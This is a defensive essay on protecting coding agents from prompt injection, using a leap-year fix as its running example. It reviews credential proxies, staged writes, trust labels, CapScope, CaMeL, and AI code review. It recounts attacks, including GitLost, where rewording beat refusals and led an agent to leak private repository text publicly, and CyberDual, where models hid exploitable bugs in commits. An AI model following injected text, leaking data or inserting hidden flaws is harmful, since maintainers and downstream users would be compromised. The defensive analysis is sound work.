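A month after GitSpawn, GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) described another case, in a coding tool of the same name. The tool's developers had blocked several dangerous git features but had left one unblocked, even though a comment in their own code named it. A project can select this feature for individual files, under any name, so GitLab concluded that no list of forbidden settings could block it. Datadog makes the same argument about environment variables, since any program can be written to treat a variable as an instruction to run something.

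These cases are strong evidence against relying on lists of forbidden settings, and weaker evidence against relying on sandboxes. GitLab advises overriding every relevant git setting on every call, or avoiding the git features that run outside programs. But vendors don't always accept that there is anything to fix. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, says that after related reports about code in project folders, AWS patched its agent promptly, GitHub paid a bounty and then lowered the severity, and OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable".

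The case for repair is stronger for code that runs too early or in the harness, provided the repair puts a boundary around the whole agent. Patching one startup path at a time has a poor record. The pessimistic view seems right about data that leaves through an approved host, because an agent that publishes code needs a destination that other people can read. The maintainer can still choose what to put inside the boundary, where an attacker could steal it. For the date library, that could be little more than the narrow token git needs to push.

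## Does it help if a proxy holds the credential?

Even if the narrow token is the only secret in the sandbox, a hijacked agent can read it and publish it through GitHub. A credential proxy is a service that holds the token outside the sandbox. It checks each of the agent's requests and adds the token, which the agent never sees.

### Possession and use

An agent that has a credential can copy it. Anyone who gets the copy can use it from any machine, for anything it allows, until it expires or somebody revokes it. If a proxy holds the credential instead, every request has to go through the proxy, and the agent's access ends with the session. But hiding the credential doesn't limit what the agent can do with it during the session.

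For example, many developers run an SSH agent, a small program that holds private keys and signs login requests for other programs. Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* explains that Docker makes this program available inside its sandboxes by default. A coding agent there can request signatures, but it can't read or copy the key. If the key works for all 30 of the maintainer's repositories, a hijacked coding agent can push to any of them while the sandbox runs, provided the network rules allow the connection. It can also sign harmful commits with the maintainer's key.

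### A push from Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine, by default on Anthropic's infrastructure. The user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic explains, and never enter that machine. When the agent has fixed the leap-year bug and pushes its branch, this happens:

1. The git program in the virtual machine presents a short-lived credential that is limited to the session.
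2. The proxy verifies this credential and checks what the push would do. It rejects any push that deletes a branch or updates something other than a branch, such as a tag.
3. The proxy swaps the session credential for the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push.
4. GitHub applies the token's permissions and the repository's rules, and accepts or rejects the push.

The proxy also used to check the target branch. Anthropic mentioned this check at the October 2025 launch, and according to an older edition of its *Configure cloud environments*, a push worked only on the session's current branch. The proxy no longer limits which branches a push can update, and Anthropic now directs users to GitHub's branch protection and rulesets to set such limits.

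GitHub applies its rules to whatever access the user connected, and Anthropic warns that a rule doesn't block the session if that access can bypass it. The date library's maintainer is an administrator, so a hijacked session may be able to push straight to main without holding the token, unless the branch rules also apply to administrators.

### What a push contains

A push consists of a short list of updates, usually followed by a packfile, which is Git's format for transferring data. Each update names a branch or tag and gives the identifiers of the commit it points to now and the commit it should point to afterwards. The old identifier is all zeros if the push creates the branch, and the new one is all zeros if the push deletes it. The packfile contains the commits, folder listings and file contents that the host doesn't have yet, in compressed form.

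A proxy can check some of this easily. The repository is in the web address and the list of updates comes at the start of the push, so the proxy can enforce a branch name and reject deletions and tags. It has to check every entry in the list, because one push can update several branches.

A forced update is harder to recognise. Normally the new commit builds on the old one, but a forced update can discard the old commit and other people's work with it. The list of updates looks the same in both cases, so the proxy has to unpack the commits and trace their history to see whether the new one descends from the old one. For the first push, if the policy requires a new branch, the proxy can simply require the old identifier to be all zeros, so that nothing can be overwritten.

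Checking which files changed takes the most work, because their names aren't in the list of updates. The proxy has to unpack the folder listings and compare them with the previous version. Git often saves space by sending only the difference from an object that the host already has, so the proxy may need its own copy of the repository to decode the packfile. Even then, it can detect only that the date code changed, and a code reviewer has to decide whether the new code is safe.

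### Why REST and GraphQL need their own rules

An agent can also change a repository through GitHub's REST interface, without using git, so a proxy with rules only for git pushes would miss those changes. The interface gives each kind of operation its own web address and method (such as GET for reading or PUT for writing). In a log from NVIDIA's tutorial for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents, the proxy refuses a PUT request that would have created a file in the repository.

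Other REST requests can merge a pull request, delete a branch or change the repository's settings. The repository's name is normally in the request's address, so a proxy can easily restrict the agent to one repository. Details such as the branch a pull request would merge into are often in the request's body, so a proxy enforcing a stricter policy has to check the body too.

Anthropic's proxy accepts REST requests only for repositories attached to the session. Its documentation describes no further limit on what those requests may do, so a maintainer shouldn't assume that the ban on deleting branches by push also applies to them. If the maintainer attaches a private project alongside the date library, an injected agent could also copy text from one to the other, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

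GraphQL is harder for a proxy to handle because every request goes to the same address. The request body specifies the operations, and it may identify a repository by an internal code instead of its name, so a proxy must interpret the whole query or refuse GraphQL. Anthropic refuses it, even if the user supplies a separate token. This breaks the issue and pull request commands in GitHub's command-line tool and makes some features, such as GitHub's current project boards, unavailable.

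### A policy for the date library

A suitable policy for the leap-year fix could have these rules:

| Rule | What the proxy has to read |
|---|---|
| The session can use only the date library's repository. | Web address |
| Its first push must create one new branch, with a name fixed in advance. Later pushes can update only that branch. | List of updates |
| It can't delete branches or push tags. | List of updates |
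| It can't force an update. | List of updates for the first push, commit history for later ones |
| It can't change workflow files. | Unpacked folder listings, compared with the previous version |
| Through REST, it can read issues and open one pull request from its branch into main. | Method, address and body |
| It can't use GraphQL. | Web address |
| Its access ends when the session does. | Session credential |

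The harness should fix the branch name before the agent reads the issue, because otherwise the stranger's text could influence the choice.

GitHub can enforce two of the rules itself. A ruleset can block forced updates, and GitHub rejects changes to workflow files if the real token lacks the Workflows permission. The proxy then wouldn't have to unpack anything. A more elaborate proxy could also protect other files, such as release scripts, which would be useful for the date library because GitHub doesn't offer push rules for public repositories.

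This policy protects well against credential theft. The agent can't leak the GitHub token because the token never enters its machine. It might leak the session credential, but a thief could use that only until the session ended, and only for requests the policy allows. By comparison, a thief with the narrow token could push to any unprotected branch of the library for up to an hour.

A proxy needs to hold other secrets too. For services other than GitHub, Anthropic lets users store keys that a proxy adds to requests after they leave the virtual machine. If the user puts a GitHub token in an ordinary environment variable, the agent can read it. The agent can still use a branch or pull request to publish anything it has read. Turning off the session's network access doesn't prevent this, because GitHub traffic takes a separate route.

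The policy also blocks most out-of-scope writes, including any to other repositories, other branches, tags or workflow files. The narrow token alone couldn't restrict the agent to one branch. The remaining risk is mostly misuse of the one permitted branch and pull request, such as an unrelated change to a build script.

The policy does not stop an in-scope harmful change. The agent pushes the harmful date code to the right branch and opens the expected pull request, and the proxy adds the token as it would for a legitimate fix.

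### Anthropic, NVIDIA and Docker

Companies can also build their own proxy. The main technical obstacle is encryption, because a proxy that can't decrypt the traffic can't read a push or add a token to it. Anthropic's deployment guidance offers two solutions.

The first is a custom tool. The agent calls the tool to push, and a service outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. Nothing has to decrypt the agent's traffic, and developers can limit the tool to very few operations, perhaps just "propose this branch".

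The second is a proxy that decrypts the traffic, checks or changes it, and encrypts it again. This works with existing programs, but the agent's machine has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, so the network has to redirect their traffic to the proxy.

OpenShell uses a decrypting proxy whose rules can specify the host, method, URL and program making the request. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the default policy allows only reading from GitHub. Git uses different URLs for fetching and pushing, so a rule can allow one without the other. But the push rules that the user adds don't check the list of updates in a push, so the agent can push to any branch that GitHub lets it change. The REST rule allows every method for the repository, which is much more than a bug fix needs.

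A request-level rule works only if it covers every program that can reach the host, and the sample policy may not meet that condition. Its entry for downloading Python packages lists GitHub's hosts with no restrictions on method or address, so the one-repository limit may not apply to Python programs. That would be a serious gap because the tutorial, as of March 2026, puts the real token inside the sandbox.

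Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's machine that matches each request's host to a stored credential and overwrites the authentication header. The agent's sandbox contains only a placeholder. But matching by host doesn't distinguish one repository from another, or a bug fix from a deletion. Docker's example also takes the token from the user's own GitHub login, so a hijacked agent can't steal the token but can use it on any repository that login can change.

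| Setup | Can the agent read the GitHub token? | What the proxy checks in GitHub requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cloud sessions | No, unless the user adds one to the environment | Attached repositories, type of push, no GraphQL |
| OpenShell tutorial | Yes | Host, method, address and program |
| Docker's sandboxes | No, if the proxy manages it | Host |

A maintainer who uses Docker can largely make up for the missing rules by storing a narrow token instead of the full login. GitHub then enforces the repository limit, and Docker prevents the token from being stolen. Stored credentials are available to all new sandboxes by default, so the maintainer should also assign the token to a single sandbox.

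Docker can also run the agent without any way to push. In clone mode, the agent commits to a separate copy of the repository inside the sandbox and can only read the original. The maintainer fetches the branch, reviews the changes and pushes them from outside the sandbox. This safeguard works only if the maintainer stores no GitHub token for the sandbox and turns off SSH forwarding, because otherwise the agent could still push by itself. Direct mode provides less separation, because the agent edits the maintainer's own working copy.

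### The proxy has to be trustworthy too

A proxy is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its own authority to act on requests from a session that an attacker may control. It can avoid the mistake Hardy's compiler made only if its rules specify which requests are allowed for the particular task, instead of allowing any request from a valid session.

Those rules also need to account for what a request can trigger. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers under the user's GitHub name, and some projects have automation that deploys software when a particular comment appears. The proxy treats a reply that triggers a deployment as an ordinary comment on an attached repository. Anthropic warns that the agent's replies can trigger such automation and suggests turning the feature off where a comment can run privileged operations.

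The proxy also concentrates risk. A service that holds thousands of users' tokens is a more valuable target than one laptop, and a proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything passing through it. More detailed rules need more code, and an attacker could exploit any request that the proxy and GitHub interpret differently, which is a good reason to let GitHub enforce the rules it can. However, a central proxy can record every request, which would help the maintainer investigate a suspicious push.

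On machines a company runs itself, Anthropic's git proxy supplies credentials only for the session's repositories. This is inconvenient when a project depends on private code in another repository, because someone has to add that repository to the session. Adding it gives a hijacked agent more to read and possibly more to change.

### When the agent can go around the proxy

A proxy doesn't help much if the agent can get a GitHub credential elsewhere. Anthropic states that Claude can use any GitHub credential a session can read, with all the access it grants, and that the agent then contacts GitHub directly, bypassing the proxy. The company advises keeping personal access tokens and saved GitHub logins where sessions can't read them.

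This advice is almost impossible to follow on an unsandboxed laptop, so the proxy has the same weakness there as the narrow token. If the agent can reach the maintainer's full login, a stricter proxy policy doesn't reduce the worst damage the agent can do.

The agent may also be able to reach the real token where the proxy stores it. Docker normally uses the operating system's password store, which can control access for each application. On Linux machines without one, Docker saves the token in a file that only the user's account can read. The sandbox keeps the agent away from that file, but an unsandboxed agent runs under the user's account and can open it.

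Running the proxy on another machine or under a separate account would protect the credentials it stores, but not the other logins on the laptop. To get the full benefit of a proxy, the maintainer has to run the agent in a sandbox or virtual machine where it can't reach any other GitHub credential.

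## Does it help to separate reading from writing?

Even with a strict proxy, the same agent reads the stranger's issue and pushes the code. The maintainer could instead split the work so that the program that reads strangers' text cannot change the repository. Two rules of thumb from 2025 help decide where to split it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta is the combination behind the Comment and Control thefts. Willison's definition, from June 2025, lists three abilities:

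- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data

On the laptop, the maintainer's agent has all three capabilities that Willison warns against combining. On a disposable machine, with a proxy holding the token, it has almost no private data left and passes his test. But it can still put harmful code into the date library, which the test doesn't catch because it only covers data theft.

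Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, builds on the trifecta and also covers changes. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

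If a task needs all three and can't be split by starting a new session with an empty context, Meta's rule is that the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

The date library's agent has A and C, so the result depends on what counts as B. If B covers only private data, the agent on the disposable machine satisfies the rule, although it can still add malicious code to the library. If the repository itself counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and the maintainer has to supervise it. The second reading seems right for a library that thousands of projects install. Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison similarly objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data.

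Starting a new session also helps only if the attacker's text doesn't carry over, as it did through AGENTS.md in Meged's attack on Codex. Anyone who splits an agent into a reader and a writer therefore has to control what passes between them.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, step by step

GitHub built GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, around this division. It entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to 28 October. The maintainer writes a file with plain-language instructions and permission settings for the agent, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow.

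GitHub's *Security Architecture* starts from the assumption that an attacker may fully control the agent. If the date library used the product to fix the leap-year bug, a run would go roughly like this:

1. A first job checks the role of whoever triggered the workflow, and stops if that person isn't allowed to.
2. A second job cleans the text of the issue. It converts HTML tags and hidden comments to plain text, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts off anything over half a megabyte.
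3. The agent starts in a container with read-only access to GitHub and a network allowlist. It reads the issue and the code, edits its own copy and runs the tests.
4. To open a pull request, the agent calls a tool that writes the request to a file. Nothing changes on GitHub. The proposed edits go into a second file as a patch.
5. When the agent has finished, another job uses a model to check both files for threats.
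6. If the check passes, a separate job with a write credential applies the remaining filters and opens the pull request.

The change the agent proposes in step 4 is a staged write. The checks run after the agent finishes, when the complete patch is available, whereas a credential proxy has to evaluate each request while the agent is running.

The filters limit the kind, number, destination and content of the writes. The maintainer lists the permitted operations, perhaps just "create a pull request", and can set a maximum for each. In GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a comment goes by default to the issue that started the run, and the agent can choose another issue only if the maintainer has allowed any target. The content filters remove suspicious links and known secrets. The secret filter matches only exact values, so it would miss a secret that the agent had encoded.

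That gap matters less than it did in the Copilot case, because the agent shouldn't have any valuable secrets. One separate container holds the key for the model, and another holds the token for reading GitHub. GitHub warns that the proxy in front of the model key doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling, so the key can still be misused. A hijacked agent could run up a bill, although GitHub limits each run to $10 by default.

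The AI threat check is the least certain step. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the checking model receives the workflow's instructions, the staged writes and the patch. It gives a yes-or-no answer for each of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. A single yes, or a crash during the check, blocks every write.

By default, the check uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that fooled the agent may well fool the check too. An attacker can also try to influence the check by putting text aimed at it in the patch. A maintainer can choose a different engine, add conventional security scanners or turn the check off. GitHub gives no miss rate for the check, and the poor record of published defences against adaptive attackers is a good reason not to assume the rate is low.

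### Where the write credential is now

The write credential exists only in the last job, which starts after the agent has stopped.

| Job | Does it use a model? | Does it read strangers' text? | Does it hold a write credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threat check | Yes, by default | Yes, where the agent's output repeats it | No |
| Write job | No | Only as data to copy to GitHub | Yes, for the permitted operations |

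This separation handles the confused deputy problem better than any of the earlier arrangements. The write job runs fixed code, so text in a pull request can't make it do something else. An attacker who takes over the agent can read and make a few proposals. For the date library, the worst out-of-scope write would be one irrelevant pull request.

The agent still chooses the title, the description and every line of the patch. GitHub lists this as a residual risk because a hijacked agent can stay within its limits and still produce content that only looks legitimate. Harmful date code would pass every fixed filter, so only the AI check could stop it before it became a pull request.

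Caches can also link the agent to more trusted jobs, as Cline's maintainers discovered. Agentic Workflows can keep a memory between runs. GitHub divides this memory into separate branches by level of trust, so a run that reads strangers' text can't leave notes for a run that reads only reviewed code.

These protections also depend on how the maintainer configures the workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. The compiler's strict mode, on by default, rejects write permissions for the agent, but a custom job with a write credential could still let a prompt injection change the repository if the job acts on the agent's output.

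Staging also has a practical drawback. The agent can run the tests on its own copy, but it has stopped by the time the pull request exists, so if the project's CI fails, somebody has to start another agent run.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Noma Security showed that an agent without a write credential could still do serious harm. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agentic workflow in an organisation with public and private repositories. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, and the only write it could make was a comment in reply. Its agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

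The attacker opened an issue in a public repository, written as a plausible request from a sales executive. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent followed the request, fetched a README file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The model had refused some earlier versions, but Levi kept changing the wording until one worked.

Staging couldn't help much here, because the write was permitted. The workflow was supposed to post a comment, and it did so on the right issue. A README also contains no password or key for a secret filter to recognise. The limit on what the workflow could read failed. A CI job's own token covers a single repository, so somebody had presumably given this workflow a broader one.

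The case fits the lethal trifecta exactly. It also shows that "read-only" is a poor description of an agent's risk, because if an agent can publish anything, everything it can read may become public. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a technology executive, Vijendra Malhotra, who advises treating every private repository the agent can reach as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

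Noma ran the GitLost demonstration on its own repositories, so it isn't evidence of how many organisations have such a workflow. As in the Invariant Labs demonstration, limiting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak. A company whose agents need code from several private repositories can't do this.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *GitLost*. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that there was no code fix and that GitHub had not yet documented the problem. According to Rojas, however, the October release added "enclaves" meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

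### Labels that travel with the data

A more general remedy is to track where information came from and restrict where it can go. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes such a system. Each agent and each item of data has a secrecy label, which is a set of tags for the private sources involved. Write $S_{agent}$ for the agent's tags and $S_{item}$ for those of the thing it reads or writes. The rules are

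$$\text{read only if } S_{item} \subseteq S_{agent}, \qquad \text{write only if } S_{agent} \subseteq S_{item}$$

An agent that may read a private repository has that repository's tag. A public comment has no tags, so $S_{agent} \subseteq S_{item}$ is false and the system blocks the write. This would have stopped GitLost without anyone recognising the attack. It would also stop the agent from posting harmless public comments, because the rule depends on what the agent may have learned, not on what the comment contains. The owner would need one agent for public issues and another for private code.

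The system recorded secrecy labels but did not yet enforce them when GitHub Next described it, and GitHub Next acknowledged that its filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system did enforce a matching set of trustworthiness labels, which determine whose text an agent sees.

### Choosing whose text the agent sees

The trust labels, which GitHub calls integrity levels, depend on an item's author and on whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

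| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Text from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Text from contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Text from accounts the maintainer has blocked |

The maintainer sets a minimum, and a service between the agent and GitHub removes anything below it. For public repositories, GitHub sets the minimum to "approved" unless the maintainer changes it.

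Nakibly and Babo found 43 hidden attacks. Setting the minimum to "approved" would have blocked the 29 that came from accounts with no connection to the project, but not the six from owners, members or collaborators.

The default would also hide the leap-year report, since a stranger wrote it. Open-source projects get many of their bug reports from strangers, and an agent that sorts new issues is useless if it can't read them. GitHub Next suggests lowering the minimum to "unapproved" for such agents. The agent can then read reports from regular contributors, but also from an attacker who has had one small fix accepted.

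Alternatively, the maintainer can endorse a single issue by adding a label or, if the project allows it, an emoji reaction. This takes a moment per issue and lets the agent keep working on bugs reported by strangers. But the endorsement covers the whole issue, and the maintainer may not have seen all of it, as in the Copilot attack. A maintainer who gives a thumbs-up to thank somebody for a careful report could also accidentally let an injection through.

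A trusted account can still post untrustworthy text. GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets that maintainer's trust level. The built-in list of trusted bots also includes Dependabot, whose pull requests to update dependencies often quote release notes that outsiders wrote.

The filter also covers only what the agent requests from GitHub, so it wouldn't catch text that a dependency prints while the tests run. GitHub describes a separate way for the cleaned text of the triggering issue to enter the prompt, so a maintainer should test whether the filter applies there too.

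A project can also restrict who starts the agent. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, agentic workflows by default ignore pull requests from forks, which most outsiders use to contribute code. GitHub also lets administrators limit new issues to collaborators with write access. Each restriction removes an entry point for attacks, but also some of the help a public project gets from strangers. In the GitInject tests, a similar restriction helped stop every attack through pull requests, but the agent could no longer do all its ordinary work.

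Automation can undo a restriction on what triggers the agent. Requiring someone to assign an issue first can provide a human check, but in GitLost a rule assigned every issue without anyone looking at it.

### CapScope

CapScope, the permission checker built by Bouras and colleagues, divides authority within a single task. It is meant for repairs like the leap-year fix, where one agent coordinates several sub-agents.

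Before any agent opens a file, a model receives the user's request and a list of the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a limit on the agents' permissions for the whole task. Nothing the agents read later can raise that limit. Each permission combines an action (read, write or run) with a scope, such as one folder or one command.

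When the coordinating agent hands out a piece of work, it requests a set of permissions $C'$ for the sub-agent. If $D$ is the ceiling, the sub-agent gets

$$C'' = \{c' \in C' : c' \preceq c \text{ for some } c \in D\}$$

where $c' \preceq c$ means that $c'$ allows the same kind of action as $c$ and has no broader scope. The harness drops every request outside the ceiling.

For the date library, one sub-agent could run the tests without permission to edit anything, while another edited the date code. If planted text in the test output led the first sub-agent to try to change a source file, the harness would block the edit. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow that edit, because the repair requires changing source files.

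Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug, such as an off-by-one error in a date-range file. They planted text in five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill file (reusable instructions for the agent), a source comment and the test output. They ran every combination of project and place three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs.

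| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the planted actions were ordinary ones, such as running one of the project's own utilities. The drop from 33 to 3 is the best evidence for dividing authority among sub-agents.

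All three remaining successes came through AGENTS.md. The coordinating agent normally reads this file, and it also helps decide what the sub-agents may do. Bouras and colleagues identify two ways such an attack can succeed. A sub-agent may get broader permission than its work requires, such as access to a whole folder when it needs one file. Or the planted text may affect how the coordinating agent describes the work, so that the sub-agent gets the permission the attacker wanted.

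In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the predicted ceiling left out the permission to edit the file with the bug. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests worked out the right edit, but the job never reached a sub-agent that could make it. The other three runs fixed the bug but reached the time limit. CapScope also took more than twice as long on average as ambient authority, partly because the model often repeated a planted action after the harness had refused it.

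The experiment was small, as Bouras and colleagues acknowledge. It used one model and no large or long-running tasks. If the runs were independent, 3 successes in 75 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 11%. An attacker who knew about CapScope would also aim for actions the targeted sub-agent was allowed to take.

CapScope needs a sandbox as well, because an agent allowed to run the tests can run any code they load, and the harness doesn't monitor what that code does. It also doesn't protect private data, since permitted search commands can read files outside a sub-agent's reading scope.

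The design also depends on a trustworthy request. If a maintainer pasted the stranger's issue into the request, the stranger would help set the ceiling. It would be safer to write "fix the failing leap-year test" and let the agents read the issue later.

### CaMeL, and why code is harder

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further and is designed to keep untrusted text from influencing the plan at all. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools, and only returns values to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

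Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a client's address in an email and send the client a report. The program contains those two steps regardless of what is in the email. A planted instruction to delete the user's files has no effect, because the model that reads it can't delete anything and the program has no step that deletes files. The email could still contain a false address, so the interpreter needs a policy on who may receive the report.

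Bouras and colleagues note that CaMeL's tests covered web and email agents, not coding agents. CaMeL would suit part of a bug fix well. The maintainer's request could become a fixed program that reads the issue, runs the tests, gets an edit to the date code and stages the result. An injection couldn't then add a step that pushed to another repository.

Larger repairs are harder to plan in advance because the right next step often depends on an error message or on what a function turns out to do, and the agent has to learn both from untrusted text. Letting the planner read that text exposes it to injection again, but without it the planner has to guess.

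Running code causes another problem. An email address stays data when the program uses it, but a test file determines what its process does once the agent runs it. The interpreter can prevent the tests from starting, but it can't track what they do afterwards, so they have to run in a sandbox.

The finished patch would also carry an untrusted label, because a model wrote it after reading the issue, the source code and the test output. A policy that allowed untrusted text into the repository could let in harmful date code, but a policy that blocked it would also make CaMeL reject the leap-year fix.

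## What harm can permitted writes still do?

Suppose the token, sandbox and proxy all work as intended, so the agent can push only to one new branch of the date library and its sandbox holds nothing worth stealing. The text in the stranger's issue could still lead the agent to make a harmful change to that branch. For example, the edit might fix the leap-year bug but also treat some expired dates as current, so a website that uses the library to check whether logins have expired would accept old ones.

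### The argument for a remaining risk

The argument has three premises:

1. The task requires authority to change code that matters.
2. Text from strangers can influence what the agent writes.
3. The token, the sandbox and the proxy check where a change goes, what kind of operation it is and which files it touches, but not whether the code is harmful.

So some harmful changes will pass all three controls. The legitimate leap-year fix and the harmful one change the same file and go to the same branch by the same kind of push, so a rule based only on those facts has to allow both or block both.

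This argument shows that a harmful change can get past these three controls, but not how often one will. A later check could still catch the change, and a maintainer might be able to make any of the premises false.

### Confining the agent to low-stakes files

The maintainer could give the agent only low-stakes work, such as documentation, translations and tests. A proxy that checks file names can enforce this. For a project that mostly wants help with translations, this restriction may be the best option.

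An agent limited to low-stakes files can't fix a leap-year bug, because the fix requires changing the date code. It's also hard to tell which files are low-stakes. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recounts the 2024 attack on xz Utils, a set of compression tools, in which the attacker hid data in test files and used a build script to activate it. A rule that treated test files as harmless would have let the attacker add that data. The attacker had made honest contributions for years, and an engineer found the backdoor by chance while investigating slow logins.

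Changes to documentation can do damage too, because people copy installation commands from a README and agents follow AGENTS.md. Changes to translations are safer, since normally nobody runs translations or takes instructions from them.

### Keeping strangers' text from the agent that writes

The date library's maintainer could also limit how much text from strangers the agent reads. GitHub's Copilot automations do this by default, ignoring events triggered by users without write access. The maintainer could go further by reading the issue, confirming the bug, and describing it to the agent in a sentence of their own, so that the agent never sees the stranger's text.

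This is probably the best objection for a project as small as the date library. If the library has no dependencies and the maintainer wrote nearly all of it, almost everything the agent reads comes from someone trustworthy. The maintainer loses a few minutes per issue.

This is harder in larger projects, because the agent has to read code and test output that many other people have influenced. CapScope stops the sub-agent that runs the tests from editing the source, but the sub-agent that edits the source still has to learn why the tests failed. The harness could pass on only the name of the failing test and a line number. That would leave little room for an injection, but the editing sub-agent wouldn't see the error message, which often explains the bug.

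A maintainer's summary can also repeat a false claim. If an attacker describes the wrong behaviour as correct and the maintainer believes it, an agent that follows the summary will write the wrong code. But the attacker would have to fool a person who knows the library, which is harder than planting text that only the agent reads.

### Tests and static analysis

The third premise is true of the token, the sandbox and the proxy, which don't examine the code, but the maintainer can add checks that do.

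The test suite is the most obvious check on harmful writes, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to test. A harmful change to date-handling code can pass every test if it misbehaves only on other inputs. The agent could also weaken the tests, although the maintainer can prevent that by making the test files read-only for the task.

Static analysis tools search code for known patterns of mistakes without running it, but they can miss vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested CodeQL, a widely used tool, on 90 AI-written samples in C and Python that an automated prover had shown to be vulnerable. CodeQL flagged none of them. The models that had written the code flagged 70 of 89 when they reviewed it.

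*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the results of two static analyzers with ground-truth labels on another set of AI-written samples. Semgrep matched the labels 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%. These rates are little or no better than labeling every sample secure, which would have been right 61% of the time because 61% of the samples were secure.

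*SeRe* (2026) cites a study in which combining several tools detected more vulnerabilities, but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant. An attacker can also run the same public tools in advance and choose a change they don't flag.

### What Rice's theorem implies

Any tool of this kind also has a mathematical limit. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This result applies to harmfulness once harm is defined in terms of what a program does.

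Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program is harmful. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

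An automatic checker that takes any program as input must sometimes miss a harmful one, flag a harmless one, or fail to reach an answer.

A checker may still work on the leap-year fix, because the theorem is about all possible programs, and a tool or a person can often prove that a particular short function is correct. A checker can avoid misses by rejecting everything it can't prove safe, but it will then reject some good code. If the maintainer wrote the date functions in a language with no access to files or the network, a simple check could guarantee that the functions never send data anywhere, though they could still return wrong dates.

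The theorem also doesn't give an error rate. It holds whether a checker misses half of all harmful changes or one in a billion.

In practice, defining harm is usually a bigger obstacle than undecidability. Sending a file to a server is the purpose of a backup program, but it would be theft in a date library. To prove that code is correct, the maintainer needs a precise statement of what it should do. The date library is an unusually easy case because the rule for leap years fits in a sentence, whereas nobody has a complete specification of a web browser.

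### How often AI reviewers catch harmful changes

Code review can catch harm that no formal rule describes, and many projects now have AI do at least part of it. In CyberDual, six models acting as attackers hid exploitable bugs in maintenance work on 14 open-source C and C++ libraries, producing 1,088 attacks that demonstrably worked. Three AI reviewers each examined every attack and could edit the code. A reviewer was credited with catching an attack only if the exploit no longer worked after its review.

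| Where the attacker hid the bug | Attacks | Missed by Sonnet 5 | Missed by Opus 4.8 | Missed by GPT-6-Sol | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit for an assigned task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| One commit resembling the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| A history of 50–199 real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
| All attacks | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

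The leap-year fix is most like the first row, where the reviewers did very well. The high miss rates in long histories are a good reason to review an agent's changes one at a time. When Yang and colleagues showed Sonnet 5 only the relevant commits, its catch rate on the same 143 attacks rose from 80% to 90%.

GPT-6-Sol's overall figure overstates the danger to a project that discards rejected changes. In 79 of its 100 misses, the model rejected the change but then repaired the wrong code, so the exploit still worked. If rejection alone had blocked the change, at most 21 attacks, or 1.9%, would have got through. But CyberDual didn't measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes, so discarding every rejected change might also block a lot of good work.

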